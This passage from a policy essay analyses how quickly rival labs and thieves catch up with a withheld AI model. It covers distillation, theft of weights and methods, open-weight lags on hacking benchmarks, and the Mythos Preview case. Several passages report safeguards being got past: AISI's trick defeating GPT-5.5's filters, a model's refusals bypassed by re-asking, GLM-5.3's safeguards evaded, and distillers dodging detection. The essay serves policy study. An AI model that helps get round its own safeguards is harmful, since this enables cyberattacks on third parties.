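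In a separate test with a similar outcome, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored their work at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had misjudged what would be good enough to publish and had struggled to abandon approaches that weren't working.

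Secret training methods are probably safer from rediscovery than secret proofs. But a rival laboratory has human researchers as well as AI, far more than 3,000 GPU-hours, and often internal models better than those it sells. Epoch AI's experiment also covers only one method, and models newer than the two that failed already exist. The results are better evidence that a rival can't yet leave rediscovery to its AI than that the rival will rediscover nothing.

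### From the idea to a trained model

Cocks needed only time to think. The Soviet physicists worked out much of the theory of the bomb during the war, but then spent years looking for uranium. AI is closer to the Soviet case, because a developer who knows the theory still needs chips and data.

Suppose two laboratories would each need three months to find the missing idea. The stronger one has spare chips and can train the model in another three months, so it is six months behind. The weaker one needs eighteen months to acquire chips and, because it can afford fewer of them, six months to train the model, so it is 27 months behind. If the developer's announcement reveals enough to halve the search, each laboratory saves a month and a half, which is a quarter of the stronger one's delay and about a twentieth of the weaker one's.

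When DeepSeek built R1, it already had a large general model and needed only to train it further, so the main thing it lacked was a good idea. When a rival is in that position, rediscovery can erase a head start within months. But if the secret is that a model ten times larger has some dangerous ability, a laboratory without the chips to train one will remain as far behind as before, even if it guesses the secret immediately.

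The comparison with Fuchs also understates what a thief gains from stealing weights. Fuchs handed over a design, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium, which is why four years passed before they had a bomb. Stolen weights are the finished product, so in the example, theft on the first day saves the weaker laboratory all 27 months. Rediscovery could have saved it only three of those months.

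A developer may also find it hard to tell when a rival has caught up. GCHQ could follow the rediscovery of its secret in published journals. But if the other leading laboratories also withhold their dangerous models, a developer sees only the rediscoveries that somebody chooses to disclose, as hboeck described for zero-days. It may go on guarding a model for years, believing that no one else has anything like it.

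## How research ideas spread between developers

Rediscovering an idea is slow partly because each laboratory has to repeat the others' mistakes. Learning from a competitor is quicker, and AI developers do it through papers, staff hired from competitors, leaks, released products and distillation. Withholding a model closes only some of these channels, so a rival's pace while the model is withheld depends partly on which channels it was using.

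### Papers, staff and leaks

Publishing a method and releasing a model are separate decisions. DeepSeek did both with R1, while OpenAI sold o1-preview without explaining how the model was trained. A developer could also publish the methods behind a model it withholds, and some proposals for a pause would have every developer publish its research. Papers already published keep helping rivals whether or not the developer releases its next model.

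Staff take their knowledge of research methods with them when they change jobs. Researchers move from the richest companies to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral in France, and also in the other direction, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete. The leaders pay more, with a junior research scientist earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Withholding a model doesn't stop people from leaving, and a pause in building stronger models may encourage it, since researchers who want to continue that work would have to do so elsewhere.

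Leaks don't depend on a release either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), listed 44 ways an outsider could get a developer's methods. The experts consulted for the study thought that attackers of any skill level could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. Some of the most valuable methods, like the transformer architecture behind today's language models, are also short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

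### What outsiders can learn from a product

Outsiders can also work backwards from a released model, whose test scores, answers and reply speed give clues to its architecture. Anyone could see that o1-preview reasoned at length before answering, but a small change in training may leave no visible trace. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

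Rivals can learn very little through this channel when a developer withholds the model. They have only what the developer announces and what its partners accidentally reveal. But even an announcement without details can persuade them that something is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin that an atomic bomb was.

AI itself may make methods easier to guess. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets, since a capable enough machine could rediscover a secret algorithm by itself. The models in Epoch AI's training-method experiment were not yet capable enough. Pruet and colleagues add that outsiders may be unable to detect a discovery made inside a small data centre. If both points are right, a developer's methods will stay secret for less time, and the developer will be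 less likely to notice when others have rediscovered them.

### Distillation

A follower can distil a stronger model without knowing how its developer trained it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to do this. The follower can have the stronger model write new training examples, copy its step-by-step reasoning, use it to clean up other data, or have it grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. None of these requires access to the weights, so a follower could gain much of the stronger model's capability even if the developer guarded the weights perfectly.

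Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can save a lot of computing power. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from Alibaba. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a laboratory come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. A distilled model may also do better on popular tests than in general use, and a laboratory that wants its model to reason well in many settings still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

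Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil R1. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

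### The dispute over Moonshot

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best public model, to develop K3. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that the company had built an internal platform to do this, which could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

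Wallstreetcn's Chinese news item *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, answered with a joke. He wrote that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot had released K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by training a leading model in fifteen days. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train a large model from scratch, but it may be enough to add distilled examples at the end of training. Moonshot could also have been distilling older Claude models for months.

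*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers complained about the lack of evidence for the claims, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

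In September, Anthropic published more detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It also accused the company of forwarding some customers' questions to Claude, presenting the answers as Kimi's and saving some of the exchanges as training data. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, but the vast majority went to Opus, a less capable model than Fable. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the general charge better than it supports what Kratsios said about Fable.

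On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three American security agencies have also named six Chinese companies in an advisory on distillation attacks (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The accusers are Moonshot's competitors and their government, so they have reasons to exaggerate. Still, Anthropic's account of the methods is detailed enough to make it very probable that Moonshot did distil Claude.

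It is much harder to establish how much distillation contributed to K3. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that Moonshot keeps private.

### What distillation cannot reach

Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. It may have missed some attempts, but a follower without access to a model can't collect millions of its answers. A model shared with partners is somewhat more exposed, because distillers already use passwords and access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and a partner's key would let them question the withheld model. They would have to do so slowly, because a sudden surge of questions from one partner would be easy to spot.

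A developer can also sell a model but withhold one ability. K3 did much worse on hacking tests than on general ones, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so Moonshot could have collected few answers to them. But this protection may be limited, because in Anthropic's experiments, distilling a strong model's general reasoning helped another model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied answers contained little about either.

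Developers who can't copy one leading company's model can try another's. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before it released its model GLM-5.3. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to the best model of another American laboratory, using an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of this ability, and Zhipu had apparently matched it less than six months after Anthropic announced the model, without any known access to Mythos. Zhipu's own research may explain part of this, but it probably helped that another company was selling a strong model.

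### Stealing methods and stealing weights

RAND calls a developer's methods and know-how algorithmic insights. Stealing weights gives a thief a single model that is ready to use, whereas a thief who steals an insight must still train a model to benefit from it, but can apply it to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a new model right away, but could have made each of its later models much more useful.

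RAND's five levels of protection for insights correspond to its five levels for weights:

| Insight level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice, with little disruption to daily work |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, divided networks, programmes to catch disloyal staff, checks on suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

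At each level above the first, the developer divides its secrets more strictly, so fewer people know any secret in full. This disrupts research more than guarding weights does, because researchers need to talk to each other but don't need to copy the weights. A developer may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

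Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that research insights needed strong protection years before model weights did. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do a rival state little good without the methods for training it, and the models whose theft would be a disaster did not exist yet. But researchers were already developing the methods for building those models. He estimated that an American lead in these methods could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and complained that thousands of people had access to them with hardly any vetting. He thought the problem was solvable, since perhaps only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

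If Aschenbrenner is right, once an old model's methods have leaked, its weights are worth much less to a thief with enough chips to train a similar model, because stealing them saves only one training run. The weights are still worth as much as before to a gang without chips, which can't use the leaked methods.

### Matching an old model with less computing power

Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to match an old model. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That is a fall by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which they round to three. For recent progress they cite *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which also finds a yearly gain of about threefold from better methods, but in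 the cost of running models instead of training them. The fourfold yearly fall in training costs that Ord applied to GPT-4 is steeper because it also counts cheaper chips.

Suppose a withheld model took 100 units of computing power to train. A developer with up-to-date methods could match it with about 33 units a year later, and with about 11 after two years (100 ÷ 3²). Small laboratories may gain less than this average suggests. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more in larger training runs.

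*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of savings in computing power. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that developers with the most computing power can use the same savings to reach higher capabilities. The performance effect normally keeps the leader ahead while others catch up with its old models.

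A pause removes the performance effect for the leader. The table below compares a leader with 100 units of computing power and a follower with 12, assuming neither buys more chips. Each figure is how much computing power it would have taken to train the developer's best model with the methods available at the start.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that continues | 100 | 300 | 900 |
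| Leader that pauses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follower | 12 | 36 | 108 |

The follower overtakes the withheld model after about 23 months whether or not the leader pauses. By the end of the second year, a leader that continues has a model nine times as far along, while the best model of a leader that pauses is still the withheld one.

A developer that pauses training may still let its researchers look for better methods, which could help it quickly make up some of the lost ground when it resumes. But its newest secrets would be methods that no rival had seen in any product, and a state with plenty of chips might rather steal those than a two-year-old set of weights.

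### Whether followers slow down when the leader stops

The follower in the table gains threefold a year whether or not the leader pauses, which is doubtful if much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Epoch AI observes that the companies with the most computing power produced many of the biggest innovations of recent years, including modern language models and reasoning models. These companies can run more experiments, and experiments take up most of a laboratory's computing budget. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If followers stay close to the leaders by copying them, they should slow down when there is nothing new to copy, and the catch-up rate *r* should fall below 1.

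Losing access to the leader's outputs would probably cause a one-time delay. Suppose that distillation lets a follower match a model with a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. The follower can use distillation to match the best model it has access to, but to match a better one that the leader withholds, it has to make up the factor of three another way. Better methods alone would do that in twelve months. RAND also puts the growth in computing power used to train leading models at about fivefold a year. A follower that could buy chips at that rate would gain fifteenfold a year from chips and methods together, and make up the loss in about five months. If it would have needed a year to match the withheld model with access to the leader's outputs, it now needs between 17 months and two years, and its average *r* is between 0.5 and 0.7. If it starts three years behind, the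 same delay matters less and *r* is between 0.75 and 0.9.

Losing the leader's ideas could slow the follower for as long as the pause lasts. If half of the yearly improvement in methods, on a logarithmic scale, came from the leader, the follower's methods would improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year (the square root of three) instead of three. With no new chips, *r* would be 0.5 throughout, and the follower in the table would need nearly four years instead of two. But nobody has measured the leader's share. It is probably smaller than one would guess from a list of famous inventions, because followers would have found some of them on their own. DeepSeek has developed efficient methods itself, partly because it is short of chips, and leaders also borrow from followers.

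Followers also rarely depend on a single leader. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's campaigns, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. Zhipu was just as willing to switch companies when Fable proved difficult. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability and published its model's weights, the others can distil that model freely. A developer that pauses alone should therefore expect *r* to stay close to 1 for as long as its competitors keep releasing better models. *r* would fall much further if all the leading developers paused, or if those that continued withheld their best models.

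## How quickly rivals have caught up with the leading models

The argument that theft matters less with time depends on rivals continuing to advance while a model is withheld. No developer has yet withheld a model for years, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary periods, when all developers were building as fast as they could. Most of it compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, because anyone can test an open model and its release date is public. The gap between them applies directly to a criminal group that has no laboratory of its own and so relies on open models. It is also a rough guide to how far behind China's laboratories are, because they made most of the leading open models of 2026.

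Epoch AI tracks general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. It also has a separate index for hacking, and Lee and Barry (2026) give the latest result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, ran its own hacking tests for its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

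| Who measured | Ability | Period | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
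| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

These figures give a rough value for the catch-up rate *r*. The lag Epoch AI measured grew by about one month over the 22 months between the midpoints of its two periods. Followers therefore made about 21 months of progress while leaders made 22, so *r* was about 0.95. The lag AISI measured shrank from around 8 months to 5.5 (the middles of its ranges) over about 13 months, which makes *r* about 1.2. The ranges are too wide to show that either figure differs from 1. In ordinary times, then, followers advance about as fast as leaders, as the second premise requires.

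### Why the measured lags differ

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. That rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher.

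Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 hadn't caught up on score alone, but the uncertainty is large enough that the two may well count as level under the generous rule.

The gap in points suggests an even longer lag. The best open models were eight points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that much progress. Since the head start *L* is measured in months of progress, eight months may be a better value for it than four.

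Raschka instead counted the days between a public closed model first scoring at least as high as an open model and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published a better open model. The lag grows by a day every day and then drops when the next good open model appears, so a single figure depends a lot on when it is measured and whose models are counted. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

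A developer with a withheld model wants to know how long that model will stay ahead. Counting back from an open model's release to the first closed model that scored at least as high doesn't measure this. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January and a new one scores 120 in June. In August somebody publishes the first open model to beat 100, with a score of 119. Counting back gives a lag of two months, because no closed model had reached 119 before June. But the January model stayed ahead for seven months, and the June model is still ahead.

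GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, seems to have kept its lead for either about two months or about seven, depending on the tests and the way of counting. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released that July, 71 days behind, which is the time between GPT-4o's release and its own. On a different set of tests, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* dates the match with GPT-4o to December, when DeepSeek released V3.

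Open models also trail by less on public tests than on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. In spring 2026 they were roughly four to six months behind across nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind across eight private ones. These figures measure how long each score stayed out of reach of open models, which largely avoids the problem with counting back. The gap had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. The most likely explanation for the difference between public and private tests is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public ones, which Epoch AI also considers plausible. But part of the difference may not be real, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform slightly worse than the originals.

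K3.1 Pro's standing depends on which of Artificial Analysis's two main indexes is used. On the one Raschka used, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was two months old. On the other, it scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Some abilities also spread more slowly than others. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

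The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1. One of these developers would usually gain little time by stealing a rival's model that is already on sale.

### AISI's two kinds of hacking test

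AISI tested two open models in 2026, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suit a technical person new to security, and the hardest would need someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

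AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag was therefore more than seven months, and the range of four to seven months applies only to GLM-5.2.

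AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. For a thief who wants an AI to break into a network unsupervised, the reason hardly matters, and the longer lag is probably more relevant.

Attackers can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts, because open models are cheap to run. A run on the range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on a network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not if it can't do one of the necessary steps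 at all. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

### Models that nobody has released

These lags are all measured from one public release to another, but developers don't release everything they build. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer finishes a model three months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after sales begin, the published lag is four months. A thief who stole the model the day it was finished would have had a seven-month lead over the open model.

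Followers also hold models back, which makes the published lags overstate their distance from the leaders. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the weights while it finished safety work. A state that can call on such laboratories is therefore closer to the leaders than open weights suggest. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether this error is larger than the opposite one, caused by models the leaders withhold. Leading American developers can afford more models that they never sell, so the published lags probably understate the true distance more often than they overstate it.

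### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case so far. Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability, and outsiders measured how soon other developers reached the same level. Anthropic's partners received the model on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public sixteen days later.

About three weeks after the Mythos announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview in cyber attack tests. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Earlier models were well behind, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in three, but this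 simulated network had no defenders, no monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms.

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in sixteen days. It must have been almost level with Anthropic already, so if AISI's comparison is right, *L* was close to zero for OpenAI on the day the hold began.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) disputes the tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that partners received in April. Several tests had also become too easy to show differences between the best models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: three to thirteen months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead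 (90% range: one to five months).

In early April, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, at a level the trend would reach in early November. GPT-5.5 was at a level the trend would reach between late June and late July. By this measure, Mythos Preview was three and a half to four and a half months ahead of GPT-5.5. If OpenAI advanced at the trend's pace from there, it would have caught up four to five months after the hold began. These estimates are so uncertain that the true gap could be anything from zero to nearly a year.

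A later AISI result supports Epoch AI. When AISI first compared the two models, neither could complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview has since completed it in three of ten runs, while every other model failed all ten.

Mythos Preview's lead also depended on the skill. Hackers have to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Epoch AI considers the jump in building exploits clear, but it is much less sure about finding flaws. Partners reported a far larger number of serious flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than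 earlier tools. A thief who stole the model in April might therefore have gained several months in building working attacks but little time in finding unknown flaws.

Criminals had another way to get this ability through GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public. The model had safeguards against malicious requests, but AISI's researchers developed a trick in six hours that got past them on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then tightened the safeguards, and AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. A gang that found a similar trick could have rented a model with close to Mythos Preview's ability within weeks, without stealing anything. But OpenAI could have monitored the gang's traffic and closed its account, which nobody can do to a gang with its own copy of the weights.

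### Open-weight models after Mythos Preview

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By late June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap, but that was premature.

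Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap without closing it. The two government institutes tested it together and published the results a week after its release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used "The Last Ones" again, along with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models score points for each stage of building an exploit. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

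| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |

At the last stage of ExploitBench, the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it on none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

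K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, and Mythos Preview had completed it three times in ten in the spring. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten runs about 15% of the time, so the complete runs alone can't show that K3 was worse. The average number of steps is more informative, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 in the spring tests. By July the best public closed models were completing the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

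K3 was much closer on general ability. Raschka puts it 95 days behind when its weights came out. Moonshot planned to publish them on 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. But K3 was further behind GPT-5.5 at hacking than the general index would suggest.

An open model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview arrived in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. In an assessment on 17 September, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

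Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had predicted this spread when it withheld Mythos Preview, so independent evidence is useful. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker can see from a published fix where the flaw is, so this tests building exploits more than finding flaws. But Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead at building exploits, a task in which K3 had never gained full control.

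None of this evidence shows that GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview. In their article of 16 October, Lee and Barry put GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, which means between mid-March and mid-April. Mythos Preview came out within that period, on 7 April, so GLM-5.3 may have reached its level or may only have passed the models that came before it.

Moonshot's next model doesn't settle the matter. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model is therefore probably weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. Nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures when Maier wrote, but the weights have been free to download since 4 November, so anyone can now test the model.

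About six months after Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 very probably had the ability that led to the hold. It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 was as good at using that ability.

### When the head start ended for each thief

The head start from stealing Mythos Preview ended at different times for different thieves, because each would have used something else in its place.

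| Thief | Alternative to the stolen model | How long the head start lasted after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American competitor | Its own model, such as GPT-5.5 | Sixteen days on AISI's first comparison, or four to five months on Epoch AI's trend |
| State that can use Chinese laboratories' models | GLM-5.3, before or after its public release | Less than six months |
| Gang willing to rent | GPT-5.5, with a trick to get past its safeguards | Weeks, for as long as the trick worked |
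| Gang that needs its own copy | GLM-5.3's downloadable weights | About six months |

For all four, stealing Mythos Preview in November would have saved far less time than stealing it in April. That supports the argument that theft matters less over time. But six months is long enough for a gang to attack many companies, and partners were using those months to repair flaws.

Conditions favoured rivals catching up, however, because nobody had paused. OpenAI, Zhipu and Moonshot were all building as fast as they could. On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, along with Fable 5 for the general public. This gave followers newer closed models to study and copy throughout the summer, and would have given a thief something better to steal than the April model. Zhipu might have needed much longer than six months if Anthropic had stopped in April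 and its competitors had withheld their best models too.

Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview only in part. Partners could query it from the first day and published some of what they found, so outsiders knew roughly what it could do and what kind of ability to aim for. A model that a developer never announced might stay ahead for longer.

The detailed record of how quickly rivals catch up covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it. Programmers can practise hacking on public software and see at once whether an attack works, which gives rivals plenty of training material. Help with designing a pathogen is harder to practise and much harder to check. A developer that withheld a model because it could give such help would have no comparable record of how soon rivals catch up.

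## Why the kind of pause sets the speed of decline

Mythos Preview lost its lead within about six months because no other laboratory had paused. Rivals' progress makes a stolen model less valuable, and a long pause that worked would slow that progress. The more effectively a pause restrains rivals, the longer the withheld model stays ahead of them.

The head-start formula shows how large the effect is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If *L* is 7 and the thief is a Chinese laboratory, the result depends on the catch-up rate like this:

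| Catch-up rate (*r*) | Head start after one year | After two years | After five years | Runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 1 month | None | 28 months |
| 0.05 | 6.4 months | 5.8 months | 4 months | 140 months |

The last row comes to more than eleven years. Even that understates the time a thief saves, because the formula measures progress in months at the pre-pause pace. A laboratory moving at a quarter of that pace needs sixteen months to make four months' progress. If it steals the model a year into the pause, it saves all sixteen months. At *r* = 0.05, the same theft saves it more than ten years.

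### When rivals carry on

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, calls one kind of unilateral pause "burning a lead". The leading developer slows down and uses the time until rivals catch up to work on safety. The head start from stealing its model disappears over the same period. Rivals normally keep pace with the leader, so even at half speed they would close a seven-month lead in fourteen months.

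Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reach a similar figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a research nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which they see as a reason not to pause alone. Their estimate also implies that a model stolen from a paused US developer would soon be no better than one the Chinese company had built itself.

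They also consider a pact between the United States and China that nobody enforces on other countries. It would last until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. For that country, *L* is about 24 months instead of seven. A theft on the first day would save it two years, and a theft after a year would still save it one, even though it never slowed down. The pact therefore changes which thief a developer should worry about most, because China's laboratories stop closing the gap and the countries still closing it have much further to go.

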